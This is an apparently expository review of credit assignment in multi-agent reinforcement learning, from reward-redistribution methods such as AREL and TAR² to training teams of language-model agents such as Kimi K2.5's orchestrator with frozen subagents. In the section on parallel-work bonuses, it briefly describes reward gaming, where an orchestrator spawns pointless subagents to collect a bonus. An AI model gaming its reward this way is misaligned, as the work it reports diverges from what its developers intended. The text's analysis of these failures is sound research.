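RUDDER's network reads one sequence of observations, which becomes very wide when it has to describe a whole team. Xiao and colleagues' AREL uses *attention*, a network layer that computes a weighted average of its inputs and learns the weights, first over time and then over agents:

1. For each agent separately, the model relates every observation to that agent's own earlier ones. A mask hides later steps.
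2. At each step, it relates the agents to one another. The model can repeat steps 1 and 2 several times.
3. A shared network processes each agent's result, and the model adds these up and turns the sum into one payment $\hat r_t$ for the whole team. Because of the addition, swapping two agents of the same type changes nothing.
4. Training minimises $\frac{1}{T}\bigl(\sum_t \hat r_t - R\bigr)^2$, where $R$ is the true return, plus a penalty on the variance of the payments.
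5. The agents learn from a mixture of $\hat r_t$ and the original late reward.

Many sets of per-step rewards add up to the same return, and the penalty selects the most even one. Equal rewards at every step would minimise the penalty but usually can't fit the data, since two episodes with different returns may pass through the same state. The model must also assign each reward before the episode's outcome is known. If it gives a positive reward for robot 1's pass on the parcel line, it has to offset that with a negative reward when robot 2 keeps the parcel.

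Xiao and colleagues proved that redistributing the reward leaves the best policies unchanged if the redistributed rewards add up to the true return in every episode. This requires zero prediction error, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that is still learning. Mixing in the original reward limits the harm from prediction errors. In one StarCraft test, the win rate was about 10 points lower with the redistributed reward alone than with the best mixture.

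### TAR²

AREL pays the team as a whole at each step and leaves the split among agents to the learning algorithm. TAR² divides the reward along both dimensions. In the version by Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, agent $i$ receives at step $t$

$$r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\; w^{\text{temporal}}_t\; R(\tau)$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return of the whole episode $\tau$. The temporal weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights add up to 1 at every step. If a step gets 20% of a return of 10 and an agent gets half of that step, the agent receives 1.

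The method assumes that the return is a sum of one term per agent and step, each depending on the agent's history, its action and how the episode ended. This is a weak assumption, because whenever the ending determines the return, dividing the return equally among all agents and steps satisfies it. The model adapts AREL's with four changes. It estimates each agent's marginal contribution by sampling subsets of the team. It takes the final observations and actions as input, so it can assign a step more reward if the episode ended well. It is also trained to predict each agent's action, which encourages it to learn features that track which agent did what. Finally, it rescales its outputs into positive fractions and multiplies them by the actual return.

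The last change keeps the per-step rewards in a sensible range, but it also gives every agent a reward of 0 at every step of an episode whose return is 0. If four correct passes on the parcel line are followed by a "keep", the passes earn no reward and the robot that kept the parcel gets no penalty, whereas RUDDER would reward the passes and penalize the mistake.

### Does the shaping argument hold?

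Kapoor and colleagues argue that TAR² preserves the best policies because its payments are a form of potential-based shaping. They set $\gamma = 1$ and define, for each agent,

$$\Phi^i(s_t) = R(\tau) \sum_{t' \le t} w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t'}\, w^{\text{temporal}}_{t'}$$

The agent's reward at each step is then the change in $\Phi^i$. But this $\Phi^i$ isn't a function of the state. After robot 1's pass, the parcel is with robot 2 whether or not a delivery follows, yet $\Phi^1$ is positive in an episode that ends in a delivery and 0 in one that doesn't. At the end of the episode, $\Phi^i$ equals the agent's whole share of the return instead of going back to zero, so the rewards don't cancel, and an agent can raise its total by raising its share.

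For example, suppose one joint plan earns the team 1 and gives agent 1 a 10% share, while another earns 0.9 and gives it 50%. Agent 1 receives 0.1 under the better plan and 0.45 under the worse one. Adding the original team reward, as the proof does, changes the totals to 1.1 and 1.35, so agent 1 still prefers the worse plan. Discounting is another gap, because the experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes a reward at step 100 worth 37% of the same reward at step 1.

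A second claim, that TAR² leaves the direction of each agent's policy gradient unchanged, doesn't follow from the argument given for it. An agent's redistributed rewards add up to a fraction $\delta(\tau)$ of the return, and multiplying a gradient by a positive factor doesn't change its direction. But $\delta(\tau)$ differs from episode to episode, so it can't be taken outside the average over episodes. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) explains the underlying difficulty, which is that one agent's action can change the rewards other agents receive later. An agent that learns only from its own rewards can therefore move away from the team's objective even if all the rewards add up correctly.

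Part of the argument holds even while the model is still learning. Because of the rescaling, TAR²'s redistributed rewards add up to the true return over all agents and steps, however poor the weights are. A team that maximised this undiscounted total would therefore have the same best joint policies throughout training. This guarantee does not cover the separate agents, which each learn from their own share.

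IMAP, Bui and colleagues' own method, fits its reward model to pairs of finished episodes so that the episode with the better outcome scores higher, and it freezes the model during each policy update. Bui and colleagues bound the gap between the agents' separate gradients and the gradient of the fitted team objective. The bound shrinks to zero if each agent's fitted action values, averaged over its policy, differ from its fitted state values by the same amount in every state. It doesn't cover the gap between the fitted objective and the real outcome, and it assumes full returns, whereas the experiments used a truncated estimate. IMAP discards pairs with tied outcomes, so it learns nothing on the parcel line before the first delivery.

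Earlier attempts to put arbitrary bonuses into potential form failed in a similar way. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes one whose guarantee held only for the first action in an episode. PIES, a cruder alternative, lowers the bonus's weight to zero during training, so the agents finish training on the original reward.

### Results of redistribution

In their main tests, Xiao and colleagues took tasks with frequent rewards and withheld the rewards until the episode ended. They used teams of 3, 6 and 15 agents in simple physics games, such as pushing a ball to a landmark, and teams of 3, 5 and 9 in StarCraft. AREL earned the highest average reward in all the physics games. It had the highest win rate on two StarCraft maps and tied with a single-agent attention method on the third. Spreading the return evenly over the steps sometimes matched AREL when agents had to cover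 landmarks, but its results varied much more between runs, and it had one of the lowest win rates in StarCraft.

In *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of TAR² on only one scenario, five marines against six in SMAClite. Under both IPPO and MAPPO, it outperformed the late reward, the even split and AREL, and only the game's hand-made per-step reward did better. TAR² performed better when they first trained the reward model alone for 2,000 episodes.

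The 2025 version used MAPPO on three SMAClite battles, with teams of 5, 8 and 10, and on three football drills. On all six tasks, TAR² led to higher reward than the even split, two versions of AREL and a related method called STAS. In football it matched or beat the best hand-made frequent reward. Removing the final outcome, the side task or the rescaling made learning slower or less stable. The comparisons report reward rather than win rates, so they don't show how many more battles or matches TAR² would win.

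IMAP had the highest average score on all nine SMACv2 scenarios, all four simulated-robot tasks and two of three SMAClite battles. The only feedback in its battles was a win or a loss, so in one respect this was the hardest of these tests. But an untrained team either wins some battles or loses them all, and if it loses them all, IMAP has no pairs to compare. None of the tests resembles a task in which twenty robots succeed once in a million episodes.

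### When the reward itself keeps changing

A redistribution model that keeps learning assigns different rewards to the same action at different times. To the agents, this looks just like a partner changing its policy. As the table for the parcel line showed, the correct rewards also change as the agents improve, so the model and the agents each change what the other has to learn.

Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a shaping potential can vary over time without changing which policies are best, as long as each step subtracts the potential that the state had when the agents reached it. Their theorem does not guarantee that a learner will cope with the changes.

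Keddouri and colleagues tested this with language-model-written rewards. They designed five features per task by hand, such as closeness to a landmark and avoidance of collisions. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, turned a written instruction into five weights between 0 and 5, and the weighted sum of the features served as the potential. The shaping payments were only about 5% as large as the original reward. Three agents trained with QMIX for 100,000 episodes under one of four conditions: no shaping, new weights every episode, weights frozen within each phase of training, or smoothed weights. Smoothing used

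$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.2\, w_{\text{model}} + 0.8\, w_{\text{old}}$$

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Condition | Covering landmarks | Foraging | StarCraft, 3 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4 | 0.1 | 98.8 |
| New weights every episode | 15.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 |
| Frozen within phases | 84.1 | 94.4 | 99.8 |
| Smoothed | 86.7 | 95.9 | 99.9 |

Where agents could already learn the task, stable weights helped, but weights that kept changing prevented most of their learning. In foraging, any hint was so much better than none that instability hardly mattered. Each pattern was observed in one task. The language model may also have contributed little, since Keddouri and colleagues did not test fixed weights chosen by hand and expect that these would have solved foraging too.

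They give several explanations for the collapse. One is that shaping rewards no longer cancel when the potential changes. But the weights changed only between episodes, so the shaping rewards within an episode should still have cancelled. Stale records are a more plausible explanation. QMIX drew on a buffer of 5,000 episodes, each stored with the shaping rewards computed when it was collected, so a single batch mixed rewards from many potentials. Storing the five feature values with each record and recomputing the shaping reward from the current weights would remove this inconsistency and show how much of the collapse it caused.

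The Q-values are another likely cause. Under shaping, the correct Q-value of an action is its original value minus $\Phi(s)$, so changing the potential shifts the target in every state, although the best action stays the same. The trained agents' margin between actions averaged only 0.027 in the landmark task, so a network that lags slightly behind these shifts can easily rank the actions wrongly.

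Smoothing cuts independent random variation in the weights to about a third, yet it lets about 90% of a new instruction through within ten episodes, while the buffer takes 5,000 to turn over. Its success suggests that the constant random variation did more harm than the occasional change of instruction. The evidence for the exact smoothing factor is weak. In a single-run comparison on the landmark task, a factor of 0.1 ended at 42% success, 0.2 at 86%, 0.3 at 57.5% and 0.5 at 85%, which looks more like noise between runs than an optimum at 0.2. The collapse was also much milder when VDN replaced QMIX, with VDN reaching 75.2% with shaping and 80.0% without it.

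Keddouri and colleagues also took a trained landmark team with 80% success, switched it to one new set of weights and trained it for 5,000 more episodes. Success fell to 0.5% or less for all three instructions they tried. The weights were constant after the switch, so continuous drift can't explain this failure. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists the relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stable the learner remains as an unresolved problem.

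## Training teams of language-model agents

The earlier sections cover teams of small networks trained in simulators, where another million steps take little compute. Developers now also apply reinforcement learning to teams of language-model agents. Each agent is a large language model that reads text, writes messages and calls tools such as a web search. In a typical team, a planner splits up a question, workers look things up, and the planner combines their findings into an answer. The agents still share a delayed reward, because a checker marks only the final answer as right or wrong.

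### Large policies and expensive episodes

These teams have few distinct policies. Often the agents share one network, which receives different written instructions for each role. But the networks are very large. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, for example, builds on a network with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word).

For language-model agents, an action is a whole message. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible messages of 1,000 tokens, so a bound like V-learning's, which grows with the size of the largest action set, is too large to be useful. The state is the conversation so far, and a long conversation almost never recurs. Training works because the model has already learned to write sensible messages from large amounts of text, and reinforcement learning only has to make the better ones more likely.

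A Markov game has a fixed number of agents, $N$, but a language model that leads a team can create agents during a task. Kimi K2.5 can create up to 100 agents for one task and make up to 1,500 tool calls. Creating an agent is itself an action, and the value of that action depends on what the new agent does.

Episodes take a lot of compute to run. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training single agents to fix software bugs, where each update can need 512 environments at once, for eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. Training a model with 14 billion parameters occupied 64 graphics processors for six to eight days. Training a team takes more compute, since every attempt involves several agents.

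Many of these methods avoid training a critic. *Group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same task and scores each one against the others:

$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The score $A$ replaces the advantage for everything written during that attempt. If all the attempts fail, their scores are equal and the group contributes nothing to the update. With eight attempts per task and a success rate of 1%, this happens to 92% of groups. A pretrained team is more likely to succeed at first than ten random robots on the parcel line, but it has the same problem on hard tasks.

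### One learner and a frozen crew

Moonshot AI avoids much of the multi-agent problem by training only one agent, the *orchestrator*, in a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026). The orchestrator receives the task, creates subagents, gives each a subtask and combines their results. The subagents run on copies of the model saved earlier in training, and their weights stay fixed while the orchestrator trains. The orchestrator treats their reports as observations from its environment, like search results.

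Moonshot cites credit assignment and stability as reasons for freezing the subagents while the orchestrator trains. The final answer doesn't show which subagents did good work, so updating every agent on that outcome would reward careless subagents when the answer is right and punish careful ones when it is wrong. Freezing the subagents removes the need to divide the reward among them and gives the orchestrator a fixed environment to learn in.

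The subagents therefore can't learn to work with this orchestrator. The orchestrator finds the best way to use the subagents it has, but training them too might allow a better result. In the climbing game, the best reply to a partner frozen on $b$ is $b$, for a reward of 7, and further training can't reach 11. The orchestrator's environment isn't completely fixed, because Moonshot saves computation by training it first with small subagents and later switching to larger ones, which changes the quality of every report at once.

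### Paying for parallel work, then stopping

The orchestrator's reward for an answer $y$ to a task $x$ has three parts:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result and is the real objective. The other two correct specific failures.

The first failure is *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does everything itself instead of delegating. Suppose it answers 40% of questions correctly alone, but only 30% when it first tries to delegate, because its instructions are vague. With $r_{\text{perf}}$ alone, training pushes it back to working alone, even if delegation would reach 60% with practice. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it for creating subagents. A bonus of 0.2 raises the expected reward for early delegation to 0.5, above the 0.4 for working alone, so the orchestrator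 keeps practising delegation.

That reward encourages *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents to collect the bonus, without dividing the work sensibly. The term $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks, so it favours feasible ones. It can't prevent spurious parallelism by itself, because pointless subtasks are usually easy to finish. For example, an orchestrator could score well on both extra terms by asking ten subagents for today's date.

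Moonshot therefore lowers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the weights on these bonuses, to zero during training. The bonuses are not potential-based. An orchestrator keeps its bonus for creating subagents even if the run fails, so while the bonus lasts, it can change which policy is best. Suppose working alone earns 0.6 and a wasteful swarm earns 0.5 plus the bonus. The swarm earns more when the bonus is 0.2, but less once the bonus drops below 0.1. When both weights reach zero, the reward depends only on the result. The orchestrator's reward does change during training, but gradually and in one direction, unlike the weights that disrupted QMIX by changing every episode.

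### Counting critical steps

Moonshot also limits how long a run may take, and counts time in a way that favours parallel work. A run consists of stages $t = 1, \dots, T$. In each stage, the orchestrator acts, usually for one step, and may start a group of subagents that run side by side. The number of *critical steps* is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Bigl( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Bigr)$$

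where $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$ and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ the number that subagent $i$ takes. Only the slowest subagent in each group counts, because the others finish while it is still working.

For example, suppose an orchestrator spends one step starting three subagents that take 20, 30 and 40 steps, then one step starting two more that take 10 each, and a final step writing the answer. The agents take 113 steps in all, but only $41 + 11 + 1 = 53$ are critical. Under a limit of 60 critical steps, a single agent doing all the work would run out. Splitting the 40-step subtask into two parallel subtasks of 20 would reduce the team's critical steps to 43. Adding a subagent with a 5-step task to either group would leave them at 53.

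Critical steps measure waiting time but not total work, so a needless subagent doesn't affect the measure unless it is the slowest in its group. Later methods penalize the work itself. In *E³-Orch* (2026), the orchestrator's reward falls as the cost of execution rises, and *s³* (2026) penalizes the tokens its teams write.

Moonshot's training tasks also favour delegation without instructing the agent to delegate. Some require searching many independent sources, some require several lines of reasoning that are combined late, and others involve long documents or large downloads. A single agent can rarely finish them within its step limit. Accuracy and average parallelism rose together during training.

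### The swarm against one agent

Moonshot tested Kimi K2.5 with and without the swarm on three benchmarks. BrowseComp has questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, WideSearch has questions that each require many facts, and the third benchmark is Moonshot's own.

| Test | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, % correct | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, % (item-level F1) | 72.8 | 79.0 |
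| In-house test, % | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On wide searches, the swarm also needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps to reach a given quality.

The table compares two ways of running a trained model. It doesn't compare frozen subagents with subagents that learn, or a trained orchestrator with an untrained one. The swarm may also use far more computation. According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, the main agent could take 15 steps on BrowseComp and each subagent could take 100.

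A single agent can achieve most of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and a long search fills it. Letting a single Kimi K2.5 agent discard old material and continue raised its score by 14.3 points to 74.9%, while using the swarm raised it by 17.8 points. The swarm has a similar advantage because each subagent starts with an empty window and sends back only its conclusions. On this test, managing memory seems to have mattered much more than coordinating agents.

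Results for the next large model support that reading. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the July launch post, reports a BrowseComp score of 91.2% when the model compresses its context after 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% with a million-token window and no compression. Memory management added 14 points to Kimi K2.5's score but less than one point to Kimi K3's. Both Kimi K3 scores apparently come from a single agent, which would put one agent about 12 points above the earlier swarm. The post gives no swarm scores for Kimi K3, so it doesn't show how much a swarm still adds.

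Moonshot appears to have kept the training method. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, an undated product page that describes the swarm as running on Kimi K3, still summarises the design as freezing the players and training only the coach. The limits have grown to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls per task. The page also gives BrowseComp scores of 15.9% for one agent and 33.3% for a swarm, but doesn't name the model. The 17.4-point gap is close to the one in the table, though both scores are far lower. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, describes changes elsewhere in the training. Moonshot trained nine specialised teacher models, merged them into one, and created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual machines in which agents can act) for training and evaluation.

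*SwarmBench* (August 2026) measures how many subagents run at once on average, and how much less time a run takes than the same work done sequentially. Among the models it tested as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Critical steps should close this gap between activity and speed. The time measure would also overstate the benefit of swarms that duplicate work, because the duplicated work would lengthen the sequential time and so count as time saved.

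### One baseline for agents in different roles

Other researchers train every agent in the team. The simplest way is to apply GRPO to the whole team, giving every agent's messages in an attempt the same score. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, found that this makes training unstable, with sudden spikes in gradient size. They trace the spikes to normalizing all agents' scores with the same mean and standard deviation.

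Agents in a team don't act equally often. A planner may call a search agent many times in one attempt and never in another, so the attempts in which that agent is active can differ a lot from the average attempt. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward over agent $k$'s own steps. The average squared size of agent $k$'s gradient contains the factor

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

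For instance, suppose one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. An agent acts nine times in that attempt and once in each of the nine failures, so half of its 18 steps lie in a successful run. For the group, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. For the agent, $\mu_k = 0.5$ and $\sigma_k^2 = 0.25$. The factor is

$$\frac{0.25 + 0.4^2}{0.09} = \frac{0.41}{0.09} \approx 4.6$$

so its gradients are typically about twice as large as they should be. The scores show why. Each of the agent's steps in the successful run gets $(1-0.1)/0.3 = 3$, and each step in a failed run gets about −0.33. An agent that acts once in every attempt has a factor of exactly 1. One with only 1% of its steps in successful runs has a factor of 0.2 and learns slowly.

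Feng and colleagues fix this by scoring each agent's steps against that agent's own mean and standard deviation, which makes the factor 1 for every agent. In the example, the agent's steps now get 1 or −1. Their analysis omits a term for the correlation between rewards and the model's word choices, which they found to be small in practice.

They tested the fix on two kinds of team. In mathematics, a solver proposed answers and a verifier accepted them or had the solver try again. In search, a verifier decided whether to call a search agent or an answering agent. The agents either shared one network or had separate ones. The table shows average accuracy in percent over six sets of mathematics problems and seven sets of search questions.

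| Task, model size and networks | One agent | Team, common baseline | Team, own baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion, shared | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, 4 billion, separate | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion, shared | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion, separate | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3 billion, shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, 3 billion, separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
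| Search, 7 billion, shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, 7 billion, separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

The fix helped in all eight cases. The average gain was 3.2 points in mathematics and 5.3 points in search, though the search average falls to 1.8 without the last row. In that case, the team with the common baseline had learned to stop calling its search agent, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the large gradients. In serial collapse, too, a team learns to leave out an agent it needs.

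Separate baselines correct the scale of the updates but don't divide credit among the agents. Two agents that each act once in every attempt still get identical scores, whichever of them caused a failure.

### Fresh runs after every update

Simultaneous updates can also work against each other, so HAPPO updates its agents one at a time. The agents updated later reuse old episodes with importance weights, which become very noisy in a large team.

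Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, apply the same idea to language models and replace the weights with new data. The agents take turns to write into one shared conversation. Each training stage goes through the agents in some order:

1. The team, including any agents already updated in this stage, attempts a batch of tasks.
2. One agent learns from those attempts, with a GRPO-style score and a penalty for moving far from its old policy.
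3. Its update stops when the divergence between its old and new message probabilities reaches a limit $\delta$.
4. The next agent repeats the process with a new batch.

Their theorem bounds the team's improvement from below by the estimated gains minus a penalty. If every agent has the same limit $\delta$, the penalty for a team of $n$ is proportional to $n\sqrt{\delta}$. If all the agents instead learn from one batch collected at the start of the stage, the second agent's data is out of date by one update, the third's by two, and so on. The penalty is then proportional to

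$$\sqrt{\delta}\,\Bigl(n + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\Bigr) = \sqrt{\delta}\;\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

For three agents that is twice as large, and for eight agents four and a half times.

The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the paper's limit of $\delta = 0.01$, the penalty for a single update exceeds the greatest possible improvement. Xie and colleagues advise using the bound as a training diagnostic.

The measured growth fits the theory. In teams of models with 1.7 billion parameters, the error from old data grew roughly as $n^{1.94}$ when agents reused one batch and as $n^{1.07}$ with fresh ones. With eight agents, accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems was 87.9% with fresh data and 58.7% without. An ablation with three agents of 8 billion parameters each, on the 2024 edition of the AIME school mathematics contest, shows what each component contributes:

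| Variant | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Fresh runs and a limit on change | 88.1 |
| Fresh runs only after every second update | 79.3 |
| One batch per stage | 71.1 |
| No limit on change | 68.3 |

A single 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 39.1%, but it received only one agent's share of the training budget, so its gap with the team overstates the benefit of using multiple agents. The version with fresh runs used only 11% more attempts and tokens than the version with one batch per stage because the experiments roughly matched the total amount of sampling.

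Xie and colleagues also replaced one member of a trained team with a stronger model. The team's AIME score immediately fell by 18% and recovered slowly. The drop largely disappeared when they first trained the new model to imitate the replaced agent's behaviour in 500 situations from the team's runs. An orchestrator that trains with small subagents and then receives larger ones faces a similar swap, though its partners improve while the orchestrator stays the same.

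The guarantee holds only when exactly one agent is active at a time, so it doesn't cover agents that write or call tools simultaneously, as swarms are meant to do. In a turn-by-turn customer-service test with tools, fresh runs raised the success rate from 45.6% to 52.9%, so the method extends beyond plain text.

### Credit for a worker and for a message

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which, unlike these two methods, is designed to determine which agent deserves a reward. A planner assigns subtasks to workers, which carry them out with tools, and all the agents share one network. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of the team's result, the share of its own tool calls that were valid, and a credit for its contribution.

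The name refers to Shapley values, but SHARP uses a much cheaper substitute. It masks one worker's part in a finished run, leaves the rest as it was, and checks the result again:

$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau \text{ without } m)$$

Leaving out one worker at a time takes one extra evaluation per worker instead of one per subset of workers. This is a difference reward that compares the team's result with and without each worker, so if two workers both find the date that an answer depends on, each gets 0 because the other still supplies it.

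SHARP can't measure a planner's credit by removing it, because there would be no run without it. Instead, it gives the planner a multiple of the workers' average credit, after setting any negative credit to zero. The result is either right or wrong, so a worker's credit can be positive only in a successful run and negative only in a failed one. The planner therefore gets 0 in every failed run, whether a worker it sent out ruined the answer or the question was too hard. In successful runs, the averaging discourages the planner from using workers who contribute nothing. If two workers were both essential, their average is 1, and a third who contributed nothing lowers it to 2/3.

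With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.6% on four question-answering tests that need search or tools. The best baseline, a planner and workers trained on the shared result alone, averaged 30.8%, and a single agent trained with GRPO averaged 27.9%. SHARP led the best baseline by 3.8 points on one test and 0.2 on another. It reduced the share of subagents that harmed the result from 5.5% to 4.4%. Like Dr. MAS, SHARP scores each agent against that agent's own mean and standard deviation, so some of its gain over the baseline may come from this scoring rather than from how it assigns credit.

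C3, another method from 2026, assigns credit to individual messages. It restores the conversation to the point just before a message, samples several alternatives from the same agent, and has the team continue from each one with its policies held fixed. A message's credit is its outcome minus the average outcome of the others. If four alternatives lead to success, failure, failure and success, the first gets $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$ and the second gets $0 - 2/3 = -2/3$. COMA needs a learned critic to make a similar comparison, but C3 doesn't, because a text conversation is easy to restore exactly.

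A run with tools is harder to restore because files may have changed along the way. Restoring them can still be fast. According to genaiassembling, Kimi K3's sandboxes take 133 milliseconds to save and 49 to restore. Regenerating the rest of the run takes more compute, and for an early message in a run of a thousand steps, that means regenerating nearly the whole run.

### Who earned the credit for a new agent?

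An orchestrator's most characteristic decision is whether to create an agent, and the methods above measure the value of that decision only indirectly. Kimi K2.5's training rewarded the orchestrator simply for creating agents, then phased out this bonus and relied on the final result to determine which agents were worth creating. SHARP rewards the planner for useful workers, but it measures usefulness by masking existing agents, so it cannot measure the value of a fact-checker that the planner should have created but didn't.

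The replay in C3 could in principle compare creating an agent with not creating one, by including both among the alternatives at a decision point. *E³-Orch* comes closest to this. During training, it branches the run at the orchestrator's decisions, plays out the alternatives with frozen workers, and assigns credit by comparing them on the result, the cost and whether the plan was complete and executable. But two branches can differ in several ways, such as the subtasks, their order and the agents that carry them out, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of one extra agent.

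Isolating the effect of one extra agent would take many runs. Suppose the agent raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%. Measuring a difference twice its standard error would take about 200 continuations with the agent and 200 without it, for one decision in one task. Training can use noisier estimates because errors average out over many updates, but checking whether an orchestrator creates agents at the right moments requires more precise ones.

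In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator decides whether to create a subagent, writes its goal, selects what it may read and which tools it may use, and sets its budget. Most earlier systems keep the goal, access and budget fixed until the subagent finishes or runs out of time. If a subagent fails, the cause may be the decision to create it, a bad goal or a missing tool. The method uses feedback from the subagents to supervise the orchestrator, so the orchestrator can get some information about the cause before the final result.

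*DynaFlow* (2026) also keeps the subagents fixed, but it trains the main agent without reward, by having it imitate the first move in runs that a stronger teacher model completed correctly. A correct run can still include unnecessary agents, and the main agent learns to copy those too. After the first round of training, the remaining errors came from information lost between agents and from the main agent's own misjudgements, so the second round used examples in which information passed reliably.

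### The missing comparison

Work from autumn 2026 hasn't settled whether subagents should learn. *DynaFlow* and *E³-Orch* train only the orchestrator, while *s³* trains teams of four cooperatively. Dr. MAS, TeamTR and SHARP mainly compare their teams with single agents and with other teams that learn together, debate or follow a fixed plan. Moonshot compares a swarm with one agent. None of these results compares frozen and learning subagents under the same orchestrator on the same tasks.

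The two approaches also suit different tasks, so their separate scores can't replace that test. Moonshot trained a huge model on wide searches with up to 100 subagents at once. The teams that learn together in Dr. MAS and TeamTR have two to eight members, who take turns, and their models are mostly a hundred or more times smaller. Freezing the subagents might be better only when they are already very good, as copies of a frontier model are. Weak subagents have more to learn, and most of the team's improvement could come from them.

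A fair test would also have to match training resources, as *s³* does when comparing teams with single agents. Where its team learner trains on 128 teams of four per update, the matched solo learner gets 512 single runs. A comparison of frozen and learning subagents could match either the number of attempts or the computing time. Both conditions generate the same text during an attempt, but training the subagents also requires computing gradients for their share of it, which in a swarm is most of the text. Matching attempts therefore favours learning subagents, and matching computing time favours frozen ones, so a full answer would report both.
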